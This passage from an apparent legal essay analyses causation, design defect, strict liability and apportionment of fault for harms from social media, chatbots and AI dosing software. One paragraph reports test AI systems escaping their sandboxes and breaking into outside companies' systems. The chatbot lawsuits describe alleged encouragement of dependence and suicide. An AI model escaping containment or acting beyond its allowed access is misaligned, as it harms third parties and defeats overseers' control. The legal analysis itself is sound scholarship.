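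But the Restatement's approach favours the majority on the addiction claim. If an app is dangerous because users can't put it down, the obvious risks are lost sleep, isolation and depression, and the murder of strangers is a different kind of harm. The radicalisation claim fits much better, because violence is one of the risks of sending violent racist propaganda to an isolated teenager, but it is also the claim most exposed to Section 230. Halligan's worry about breadth is really about evidence, and a court could also address it by demanding strong proof that the platform changed the particular user.

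A plaintiff whose father was killed in the 2015 church shooting in Charleston, South Carolina, sued Meta. According to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Claims Against Meta Over South Carolina Mass Shooting*, a divided federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Facebook's recommendations, and added that the claims would fail even without the statute.

The majority in *Patterson* held that Gendron's decision broke the chain of causation, and it did not ask how the platforms had chosen what to show him. The causation ruling would therefore be the same for a feed that an engineer had ordered by hand.

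### Indifferent help

Victims can also argue that a platform helped the attacker. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American statute that makes people liable for aiding terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". ISIS had claimed the attack, which killed 39 people. The family said the companies knew ISIS used their services, that their algorithms recommended ISIS material to people likely to watch it, and that they removed too little of it.

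The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. Justice Thomas described their relationship with ISIS as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", the same as with their billions of other users. The algorithms matched any content with any user likely to want it, and Thomas regarded the algorithms as part of the service's infrastructure. He thought that a company offering a general service to the public, as phone companies do, does not thereby become an accomplice of customers who misuse it.

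Liability for aiding someone requires more than contributing to the harm. The Court asked whether the companies had consciously taken part in the attack, and found that they had not, because their help to ISIS was neither deliberate nor closely connected to the nightclub attack. The ruling therefore does not settle claims like the one in *Patterson*, which concerned the companies' own allegedly defective design.

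The distinction that mattered in *Taamneh* was between serving everyone alike and choosing to help a wrongdoer, and a company can do either with a learned or a hand-written algorithm. A feed that lists posts newest first is as indifferent to ISIS as a learned recommender, whereas a hand-written rule that moved ISIS videos to the top would favor them. So although Thomas looked at how the algorithms worked, the case gives little support to the technique approach.

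### When the user is the one harmed

The *Patterson* majority's footnote leaves room for claims by people whom a platform harms directly. Halligan had "little doubt" that such a plaintiff could show that a platform's design was sufficiently connected to damage to a young user's mental health. A Los Angeles jury has accepted one such claim, and the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Claims by plaintiffs one step removed from the user have done worse. In November 2026, a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

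Suicide is harder, because the person who dies also makes the final choice. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, with exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a negligent defendant is liable if the negligence caused an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide, but usually not if the person understood the act and could have refrained. English law is more generous to claimants. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a factory worker suffered a severe head injury in an accident, became depressed as a result and killed himself six years later. The House of Lords held his employer liable for the death, because the depression had impaired his judgement and the suicide was therefore not a free and informed choice.

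Families are now bringing such claims against chatbot makers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots that play fictional characters on the app Character.AI, and had become attached to one of them. She alleged that the company designed the app to seem human and keep children engaged, without adequate safeguards. She also sued Google because of its links with the company and its founders.

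In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She accepted, for that stage of the case, that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk of harm, which was enough to establish a duty of care. She did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with his mother and several other families, so no jury considered that question.

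In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a San Francisco court in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died that April, sued for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his dependence on it, discouraged him from confiding in his family and given him information about suicide methods, and that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm without stopping the conversations. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. The court had not ruled on causation by early 2026.

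These defences raise two separate issues. If Adam Raine would have died when he did without ChatGPT, the claim fails on but-for causation. If ChatGPT did make a difference, OpenAI could still argue that his suicide was a superseding cause. This argument looks weaker here than in *Patterson*. A company that offers a conversational system to millions of teenagers can expect some of them to be suicidal, and OpenAI's monitoring of messages for self-harm suggests that it did. If OpenAI handled those conversations carelessly, its conduct was careless because of the risk of suicide. Under *Tate*, though, a Californian defendant could still demand proof that the young person had lost control, at least in a negligence claim.

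### The professional who follows the tool

The nurse's choice to inject 50 milligrams also comes between the system and the injury, but the clinic's software exists so that nurses will act on its recommendations. A developer whose carelessness produced the wrong number can hardly call it extraordinary that a nurse believed it. That remains true even though the nurse carelessly missed a tenfold error, because busy staff make such mistakes and clinics install the software partly to prevent them.

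The answer changes if the nurse stops relying on the software. If a pharmacist phones to say that 50 is a dangerous mistake and the nurse knowingly gives it anyway, many courts would treat the nurse's decision as a superseding cause. Ignored warnings fall between these two cases. If the screen shows "check this dose" once a month and the nurse clicks past it, the developer has a fair argument that the nurse took over responsibility. If the same warning appears on every prescription, staff will soon stop reading it, as the developer should know.

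American drug makers have a related defence, the learned intermediary rule. They can usually fulfil their duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor, who then advises the patient. A developer of dosing software might want the same protection, but the rule concerns warnings about a drug's known risks, and telling a nurse to double-check does not correct a mistaken dose of 50 that resulted from the developer's carelessness.

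The kind of system can influence these judgements indirectly. A nurse might reasonably trust a table that has been right for ten years, while accepting a dose from a general chatbot might be more careless. But a chatbot's confident explanation may persuade more nurses than a bare number, which would make their reliance more foreseeable to the chatbot's maker. In both cases the court would consider how people use the tool.

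### When no person made the choice

A company might also argue that its AI system, rather than another person, made the intervening choice. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after its website chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about discounted fares, suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

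California has since barred the argument by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, signed in October 2025 and now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), justified the bill partly by citing cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

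The law is narrow, as Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* points out. It does not impose strict liability, and the claimant must still prove the ordinary parts of the case. The California Legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences remain. A defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault. OpenAI, for example, could not escape the Raine family's claim by saying that ChatGPT chose its own words, but it could still argue that nothing it did caused the death.

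Developers could use the remaining foreseeability defence to revive part of the old argument. The developer in version B of the overdose cannot argue that the model produced 50 by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted that the model would produce 50 for this patient. Courts can deal with this by asking whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A developer can foresee that a badly tested dosing model will sometimes recommend dangerous doses without predicting the exact output, just as the contractor in *Derdiarian* did not need to foresee a seizure.

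AB 316 applies only to AI, which it defines by a system's ability to infer from its input how to generate outputs. So it is formally a rule about a kind of technology, and it probably doesn't cover the mistyped table in version A. But its effect is closer to that of the contribution approach. It takes away the excuse that the system acted autonomously. Nobody would seriously say that of a table, so only the makers and users of more sophisticated systems could have tried it.

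Autonomous systems have done things that no person specifically chose. Techdirt describes two incidents that became public in July 2026. An OpenAI system under test found an unknown software flaw, escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had also broken into outside systems. Anthropic had told the models in some prompts that their environment was simulated, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. Techdirt reports that lawyers generally think criminal hacking charges are unlikely, partly because the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access and no human decided to break in.

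Negligence law can apply without that decision. A company that tests a system's hacking ability builds a closed environment because the system might otherwise attack somebody. If the company builds it carelessly and the system gets out and breaks into someone's computers, the break-in is within the risk that the environment was meant to prevent, much like a car coming through a flimsy barrier. The victim would still have to prove the carelessness and a loss that the law recognises.

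When a user instructs an agent, a court also has to decide whose act it was. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over the Assistant, an agent in Perplexity's browser that shops on Amazon through users' own accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that a trial judge ordered a temporary halt in March 2026 because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. The Ninth Circuit set that order aside on 4 August. The hacking statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and the judges held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and that, on the facts before them, the users rather than Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers.

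The judges expressly declined to say whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. So their reasoning doesn't necessarily defeat claims by people injured by an agent, even though it moves the legally important act from the company to the customer. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the holding is narrow. It concerns who accessed a computer, and a statute about access may need a single answer to that question, whereas tort law allows several people to be causes of one injury. If a user asks an agent to buy toilet paper and the agent damages a shop's systems because its developer never tested it properly, the user's instruction and the developer's carelessness are both but-for causes of the damage. The instruction would be a poor candidate for a superseding cause,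 because an ordinary shopping request is the most foreseeable use of such a product.

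## Is contribution enough, or must the design also be at fault?

A car makes a necessary and nontrivial contribution to every crash it is in. The proximate cause requirement wouldn't protect the carmaker, since crashes are among the most foreseeable results of selling cars. If contribution were enough for liability, General Motors would owe damages to people hit by its cars, even when the driver was drunk, or was careful but skidded on ice. Carmakers would have to add the expected damages to the price of every car, and would in effect insure all driving.

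A carmaker contributes to a crash, but so do the road builder and the oil company. Contribution alone gives a court no reason to hold the carmaker liable rather than one of them. The same applies to software that correctly recommends 5 milligrams of a drug to a patient whom the dose harms because of an undetectable condition.

### What product law adds

Even strict product liability requires a defect as well as a causal contribution to the harm. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court case that launched the modern American doctrine, a home power tool threw a piece of wood at its owner's forehead because its screws were too weak. The court held the manufacturer liable without proof of negligence, but only because a defect in the tool caused the injury. A car that hits a child because its brakes failed probably has a defect, but a car that does so because the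 driver was texting does not.

A product can be defective because one copy was made incorrectly (a manufacturing defect), because it lacked a necessary warning, or because its design was unsafe. Design defects are the hardest to judge because every copy matches the design, so the court needs some other standard for judging the design itself, and American courts use two.

### What users expect

Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader on a California building site. When the loader began to tip on sloping ground, he jumped out, and falling lumber hit him. He argued that the machine should have had outriggers for stability, a seat belt and a roll bar. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that a claimant in this position can prove a design defect in either of two ways.

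Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. The jury considers how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would have been.

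The same court narrowed the consumer-expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). Another car had struck Terri Soule's Camaro, and its left front wheel broke loose and smashed the floor into her ankles. The court held that jurors may rely on ordinary expectations only where everyday experience tells them how safe the product should be. Drivers know that a car shouldn't explode while waiting at a traffic light. They have no idea how a wheel assembly should behave in a particular angled collision, so in such cases the jury needs experts and the risk-utility test. (Soule kept her $1.65 million anyway, because the court thought the wrong instruction had not affected the verdict.)

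A tenfold overdose resembles the exploding car. Jurors don't need an expert to tell them that dosing software shouldn't recommend ten times the right amount, and they don't need to know whether the number came from a table or a neural network. A subtler error, such as a dose 15% too high for a patient with failing kidneys, is more like Soule's wheel, and jurors would probably need an expert to judge it.

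This test has a weakness for chatbots. People who know that language models make things up may expect less of them, and a company could lower those expectations further with a disclaimer on every page. But the patient never read the disclaimer or chose the software. The new European product liability directive avoids part of this problem because its standard is the safety that a person is *entitled* to expect. It also requires courts to consider any ability of the product to keep learning after its release, which is one of the few places where a defect test considers something close to technique.

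Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, would apply a similar idea to negligence. In product cases, courts sometimes let a jury infer a defect from the malfunction itself, as when a new car's steering suddenly fails. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he proposes that a claimant should reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, or behaves much as a person committing a crime or an intentional tort would. A chatbot that tells a nurse to inject 50 milligrams would probably meet this test.

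### A safer design at a reasonable cost

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) goes further than *Soule* by making consumer expectations only one consideration among several. Under section 2(b), a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks and "the omission of the alternative design renders the product not reasonably safe". The claimant normally has to identify that alternative, whereas under *Barker* the manufacturer has to justify the design it chose. Connecticut's highest court rejected the alternative-design requirement in *Potter v. Chicago Pneumatic Tool* (1997), partly because claimants would need expensive experts even where jurors could see the defect.

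For the clinic's software, one obvious alternative is a hard dose limit. The software would refuse to display any dose above a fixed ceiling for the drug, say 10 milligrams. Suppose the limit costs $2 per patient and prevents 3 overdoses per 1,000 patients, each of which would cause $5,000 of harm:

expected saving = (3 ÷ 1,000) × $5,000 = $15 per patient

The limit saves $15 for every $2 spent, so leaving it out is a design defect. It would still be worth adding at any price below $15, or at $2 if it prevented only one overdose in every 2,500 patients. If 1 patient in 1,000 properly needs more than 10 milligrams and the limit causes a delay that costs that patient $1,000, the average cost per patient rises by $1 to $3, which is still far below $15.

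The calculation is the same for the mistyped table, the model trained on bad records and the chatbot, provided the limit costs the same and works equally well in each. The limit applies to the number the software produces, however the software arrived at it. So the missing limit is a defect in versions A, B and C.

The patient must still show that the defect contributed to this injury. The limit would have stopped the overdose because 50 milligrams is above it. If the software had wrongly recommended 9 milligrams for an unusually sensitive patient, it would have been just as defective, but this argument would fail because the limit would have let the dose through.

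### Where technique enters

The weak point in that calculation is its assumption of equal costs. If a table or a numerical model outputs a number, a program can compare it with the ceiling at once. A chatbot outputs a paragraph, so another program first has to find the dose in the text, work out the unit and the drug, and notice if the answer says "twice a day". Suppose this process catches only two of the three overdoses, saving $10. The limit is still worthwhile if the process costs $6, but not if it costs $12.

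| Version | Cost of the limit per patient | Overdoses prevented per 1,000 | Saving per patient | Is the missing limit a defect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (table) | $2 | 3 | $15 | Yes |
| B (trained model) | $2 | 3 | $15 | Yes |
| C (chatbot), cheap text check | $6 | 2 | $10 | Yes |
| C (chatbot), expensive text check | $12 | 2 | $10 | No |

If the text check is expensive, the chatbot's developer wins a case that the table's developer loses, although the injury and the legal rule are the same. Technique matters here because it affects which safer designs exist and what they cost. A cheaper text check would change the result, but a rule that classed language models separately would not adjust to it.

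Technique also affects which other fixes are possible. A developer can test every cell of a hand-written table overnight against published maximum doses. Nobody can test a trained model on every combination of age, weight and kidney function, so the realistic alternatives for version B include cleaner training records and more testing on unusual patients. A patient in version A may not need to show that an alternative existed, because under the Restatement a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was, and the programmer plainly intended 5. A court might reply that the typo is in every copy and is therefore part of the design. The manufacturing defect argument is much weaker in version B, because nobody ever intended a particular dose for this patient.

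A claimant might also argue that the developer should have used a different, safer technique, such as a table instead of a language model. Courts then have to decide whether the alternative is a version of the same product or a different product. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), a passenger injured in a Volkswagen Microbus argued that it protected people in front less well than an ordinary car. A federal appeals court refused the comparison because the van's flat front gave it its space, and buyers could see that. A developer could similarly say that a table can't answer a nurse's follow-up questions. That defence would be strong for a general assistant but weak for software that the clinic uses only to look up doses, where the ability to chat adds little benefit to weigh against the danger.

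How a company releases a model matters as much as how the model works. Ramakrishnan considers a chatbot that might encourage a suicidal user. Its developer can test how often that happens and train the model to do it less. If users reach the model only through the developer's own servers, the developer can also monitor conversations, direct people to mental health resources and correct new faults. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) for anyone to download, it loses those options, and other people can remove the safety training. The safer designs available for the same algorithm therefore depend on how it is released, and one safer design is not to publish the weights. Ramakrishnan also notes that publication lets outside researchers do safety work they can't do otherwise, and a court would have to weigh that benefit against the risks.

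### Is software a product?

These tests apply only to products. Section 19 of the same Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if they are distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way. Services don't count. The drafters wrote when software mostly came on disks, and they left its status largely open.

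Courts had already reached mixed results in cases about harmful information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after using a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it accepted earlier rulings that aeronautical charts are products, because a chart is a technical tool that a pilot uses mechanically. It also suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product. A dosing program is more like an aeronautical chart than a book.

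In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a New Jersey mother sued over a points formula that courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend if released before trial, after a man who had recently been released allegedly murdered her son. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the formula was not a product because it was neither tangible nor sold commercially, and because recommendations and guidance are not products. The formula was simple, but the same reasons would have applied equally to a neural network.

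The judges in the social media cases disagreed about how product liability law applies to platforms. In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases, dismissed the product liability claims because she did not regard the platforms as products, but let the negligence claims continue. A month later, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, declined to decide whether a whole platform is a product. She instead asked whether each feature resembled something in a tangible product. She found that parental controls did, comparing them to child-resistant caps on medicine bottles.

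Later rulings have mostly moved towards treating apps as products, at least at the start of a case. A federal judge in Florida did so for the dating app Grindr in *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), reasoning that the company had designed, distributed and profited from the app and was best placed to control its risks. In *Garcia*, the Character.AI case, Judge Conway allowed product claims that concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The Buffalo families' addictive-design claim in *Patterson* also persuaded a majority of the judges, but it failed on causation. None of these decisions depended on whether the software was rule-based or learned.

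The distinction between an app's design and the ideas it expresses is harder to draw for a chatbot than for a feed. When the clinic's language model writes "50", that output is both the dangerous idea and the software's faulty operation. Courts could treat the dose as expression, like the mushroom book, or as the output of a malfunctioning tool, like the chart. The best guide seems to be the use the developer sold the model for, which favours treating the dose like the chart.

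### The K.G.M. trial

A claimant who can't establish that software is a product can still sue for negligent design. The first social media addiction case to reach an American jury was tried on that basis. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M., testified that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and was on social media "all day long" as a child. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial, which left Meta and YouTube as defendants. Her lawyers focused on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications.

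The judge told jurors to ignore the content of what she had watched, because of Section 230. After about a month of evidence and more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury answered seven questions about each company on 25 March 2026. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), they ran, slightly shortened, as follows:

1. Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?
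2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?
3. Should Meta have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Should Meta have known that users would not realise the danger?
5. Did Meta fail to warn adequately?
6. Would a reasonable platform designer or operator have given a warning or instructions?
7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

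The jury answered yes to all seven questions. It gave the same answers on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). If it had found no negligence, the form would have directed it to skip the causation question and go to the questions about warnings. K.G.M. would therefore have recovered nothing on the design claim from a carefully designed platform, even if the platform had contributed to the harm.

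The jury answered no question about a defect, a reasonable alternative design, or the kind of algorithm, and it did not have to say which features it thought careless. A programmer can write an endless feed or autoplay in a few lines of code, so the verdict can't show whether the learned recommendation system made any difference.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages. It then found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $3 million in punitive damages, of which $2.1 million was against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Two jurors consistently sided with the companies, but California requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree on a civil verdict.

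Meta had a serious argument on causation. It pointed to K.G.M.'s turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube said she had averaged about a minute a day on YouTube Shorts, its scrolling feed of short videos. K.G.M. had to prove that social media was a "substantial factor" in her struggles, which under California law makes it a cause, although Huamani and Ortutay write that she did not have to prove it caused them.

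After the verdict, Meta argued that K.G.M. had been addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Judge Kuhl rejected this argument on 9 June (the date given in Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026) and refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her ruling as finding substantial evidence that Meta's design features caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". K.G.M.'s lawyers say in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026) that the judge also found enough evidence of "a willful and conscious disregard" for young users' safety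 to support the punitive damages against Meta.

Meta's argument and the judge's finding are easier to reconcile than they look. Without posts, Instagram would addict nobody, so the content was certainly a but-for cause. But the useful comparison is between the Instagram that Meta built and a more carefully designed one showing the same posts. If K.G.M. would have been healthier using the more careful version, Meta's design contributed to the harm, even if the posts did too. Whether Section 230 allows a court to separate design from content is a question for the appeal, which Meta filed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

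The second Los Angeles trial would have tested the theory again. Two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., alleged that addictive platforms had caused their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Meta settled on 30 October, during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). Snap settled on 2 November, and Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) notes that TikTok and YouTube had already settled. K.G.M. therefore remained the only one of these cases to reach a verdict.

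States have won much larger sums in verdicts and settlements, mostly without having to prove that a platform injured a particular person. The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about its platforms' safety (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). In August, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland under their consumer protection laws, and 29 states joined in claims that it had illegally collected children's data. The jury was only advisory, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers was to make the final decision (Bansal, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, 2026). She approved a $17.1 billion settlement with the 29 states on 26 August (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

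### Paying without a defect

Some scholars would drop the requirement of a defect for AI. A defect test has a gap, which the economist Steven Shavell described in 1980. Suppose the developer adds the dose limit and takes every other worthwhile precaution, but one in 1,000 patients still gets an overdose, an average harm of $5 per patient. The software has no defect, because no affordable design would prevent the remaining overdoses, so the patients bear the loss. If the software saves the clinic only $3 of nurses' time per patient, it does more harm than good, but the developer keeps selling it. Courts very rarely declare a whole type of product defective on the ground that its total risks exceed its benefits. If the developer had to pay for every overdose, it would lose $2 per patient and either improve the software or withdraw it. Strict liability affects how much of an activity people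 undertake, as well as how carefully they do it.

American law already imposes strict liability for activities such as blasting that courts class as abnormally dangerous. Under section 20 of the third Restatement's volume on physical harm, the activity must carry a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Dosing software fails both conditions, because a $2 limit removes most of the danger and clinics use such software every day. Training a highly capable new model comes closer to meeting them, since few companies do it and some people think it could cause a catastrophe that no known precaution reliably prevents. Ramakrishnan cites Renee Henson as defending strict liability for catastrophic harm from AI on this basis, and Gabriel Weil as suggesting that it might apply to general-purpose models but not narrow ones. Weil's suggestion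 would tie the rule to a kind of system, an approach that a later section discusses.

*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, makes the more ambitious argument that handing care over to a machine is itself a wrong. On its account, tort law expects people to notice others, understand their situation and adjust in time to avoid hurting them. Someone who uses dynamite gives up that ability, because an explosion can't be stopped when a passer-by appears. The article uses this to explain the old strict liability cases, including an English landowner's liability for a burst reservoir in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868) and a construction company's liability in 1927 for blasting rock onto a railway. It also uses this to explain why early American courts, including a Georgia court that blamed the danger of cars on "the ferocity of those who drive them", refused to class cars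 with dynamite, since drivers stayed in control.

On this theory, a company should face a negligence rule when it uses AI to assist a person and strict liability when it uses AI to replace one. A nurse who reads the software's recommended dose and decides whether to give it is still exercising care. If the clinic connected the software to a pump that injected the drug with nobody watching, the clinic would owe compensation for any overdose, even if the pump was safer on average than a nurse.

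This is the best argument for strict liability that does not depend on economics, and it applies whatever the kind of algorithm. A pump that follows a mistyped table replaces the nurse just as completely as one that follows a neural network. But the theory covers too much. Traffic lights and automatic lifts also replaced people who could see and react, and hardly anyone thinks that installing a lift wrongs its passengers. The theory also depends on a comparison with dynamite that fits AI badly, because a driverless car does detect a pedestrian and brake. The article's answer is that correlations in data are a poor substitute for human understanding. As systems improve, that answer has to rely less on what machines can't do and more on the value of human attention for its own sake. An injured person may not value that attention if a human driver would have been more likely to hit them.

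### Incentives, insurance and fairness

Shavell's argument assumes that the developer collects the benefits of its software as well as paying for the harm. Suppose the software also chooses better doses for most patients, saving an average of $8 per patient in later illness, but the clinic can't bill anyone for that. The software now does $11 of good and $5 of harm per patient, but a developer that earns $3 and pays $5 will still withdraw it. This is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring negligence for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, since a court deciding what was reasonable can count benefits that the developer doesn't capture. The argument is weaker for a social media feed, because its owner sells advertising against almost every minute of use.

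Very large harms cause another problem, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of causing a $20 billion disaster, and could halve the risk by spending $8 million. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $100 million. Under strict liability, it reduces the developer's expected payment only from $10 million to $5 million, so the developer saves money by skipping it. Under negligence, the developer expects to pay $10 million if it skips the precaution and nothing if it takes it, so it spends the $8 million. This works only if a court can tell afterwards which precautions were reasonable, which may be difficult for new kinds of AI system.

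Ramakrishnan's other worry applies to tort liability in general. Developers know more than anyone else about the risks of their models, and the prospect of lawsuits discourages them from looking for more risks or publishing what they find. For example, the states' case against Meta alleged that it had ignored warnings from its own researchers, and those warnings would not have existed if Meta had employed no researchers. In principle, strict liability reduces this problem because liability no longer depends on what the developer knew. But the developer's research could still help claimants prove that the system caused their injuries. Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule will solve the problem without regulation that requires developers to investigate.

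The insurance argument for strict liability goes back to Justice Roger Traynor's opinion in the California Supreme Court case *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), in which a bottle had exploded in a waitress's hand. Traynor argued that an injury can ruin one person, whereas a manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost over everyone who buys the product. The legal scholar George Priest replied in 1987 that tort is an expensive way to provide insurance, because lawyers take a large share of the money and buyers pay for cover against pain and suffering that few people choose to buy. AI adds another difficulty, since one faulty model may serve thousands of clinics, which would then all have overdoses in the same week. Some insurers have responded with a rule based on technique. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses, published by the insurance-data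 company Verisk, that exclude harm from generative AI from ordinary business liability policies.

A few schemes do compensate people on the basis of causal contribution alone. American workers' compensation covers job-related injuries without requiring proof of fault, but workers usually can't sue their employer for pain and suffering. The American vaccine injury programme, which Congress created in 1986, pays people whom a vaccine probably harmed, even when the vaccine was properly made. A small tax on each dose funds the programme, and payments for pain and suffering are limited to $250,000. New Zealand has covered nearly all accidental injuries since 1974. This in effect insures all driving, but the money comes from levies on fuel and vehicle registration, not from charges on carmakers. These schemes depend on spreading the cost widely and keeping each payment modest, which an ordinary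 tort judgment against one developer doesn't do.

The patient did not choose the software and gained little from the clinic's savings, so it seems unfair for the patient to bear the last $5 of harm. But the rule also has to be fair between software and people. Suppose careful nurses working without the software cause 4 unavoidable overdoses per 1,000 patients, and the software, used alone, causes 1. The nurses cause $20 of harm per patient, and nobody has to pay for it because nobody was careless. The software causes $5 of harm per patient, and its developer would have to pay for all of it. Applying strict liability only to the software would make the safer method more expensive, and some clinics would go back to the nurses.

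## How is responsibility divided among several contributors?

A court that finds dosing software defective must still decide how much its developer has to pay. The clinic may have switched off a safety check, and the patient may have left a kidney condition off the admission form. If all of this helped to cause the injury, the court has to assign each party a share. Vandall points out in *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* that the rules for dividing responsibility matter more than they first appear to, because they decide who bears the unpaid share when one party is bankrupt or missing from the case.

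### Who owes what

Courts in England and most American states use comparative fault, which reduces a claimant's damages by the claimant's own share of the blame. A patient who loses $100,000 and is 10% at fault recovers $90,000. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C. keep an older rule called contributory negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault*, so a patient who is even 1% at fault usually recovers nothing.

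Most other states have compromised by barring recovery once the patient's share of fault reaches a threshold. Where the threshold is 50%, a patient who is 49% at fault for a $100,000 loss recovers $51,000, and a patient who is 50% at fault recovers nothing. Some states set the threshold at 51%, so a patient who is 50% at fault still recovers $50,000.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share of the award. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the full award from any defendant at fault, and that defendant must then seek the others' shares from them. Joint and several liability is the normal rule in England, and the European Union's new product liability directive also uses it. Many American states have abolished it or kept it only for defendants with a large share of the responsibility, such as more than 50% in Texas or at least 60% in Pennsylvania.

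Suppose a jury gives the clinic 60% of the fault, the developer 30% and the patient 10%, for a loss of $100,000.

| Rule | Developer owes up to | Clinic owes up to | Patient collects if the clinic is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $30,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Joint and several above 50% | $30,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |

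The jury's findings are the same in every row, but the developer could owe $30,000 or $90,000 depending on the rule. The choice of rule therefore matters a lot to a rich developer when the deployer or user has no money.

### What jurors weigh

Under Section 8 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000), jurors consider the nature of each person's conduct, including whether the person knew or cared about the risk, and "the strength of the causal connection" between that conduct and the harm.

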